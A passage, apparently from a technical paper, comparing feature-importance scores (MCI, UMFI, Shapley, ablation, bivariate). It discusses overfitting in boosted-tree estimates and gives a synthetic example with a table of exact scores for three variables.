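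Part of this difference comes from the design. The boosted trees kept settings tuned for the full set of features, which can make them overfit when given only one feature. But analysts who estimate MCI also train models on many small subsets, and those in the bloodstream infection study used boosted trees with default settings. If overfitting pushes a small subset's estimated value below zero, a feature can appear to add information just by bringing the estimate back towards zero. Repeating the older tests with better learners could therefore change the MCI scores noticeably.

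Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also give an example that would make a good test for MCI and UMFI. Let Z and W be independent normal variables with variance 1, let Q be a noisy version of Z with variance 1 and correlation ρ to it, and let Y be the product ZW plus noise. With ρ = 0.8 and explained variance as ν, the exact scores are:

| Score | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
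| Shapley | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| MCI | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| UMFI (regression) | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

MCI and UMFI agree here, and both give Q substantial credit because it can replace Z when the data contain W. The bivariate score does not detect any of the three features. An experiment with this design could check whether MCI and UMFI come close to these values with a realistic amount of data. None of the gene or blood tests can check this because their true scores are unknown.
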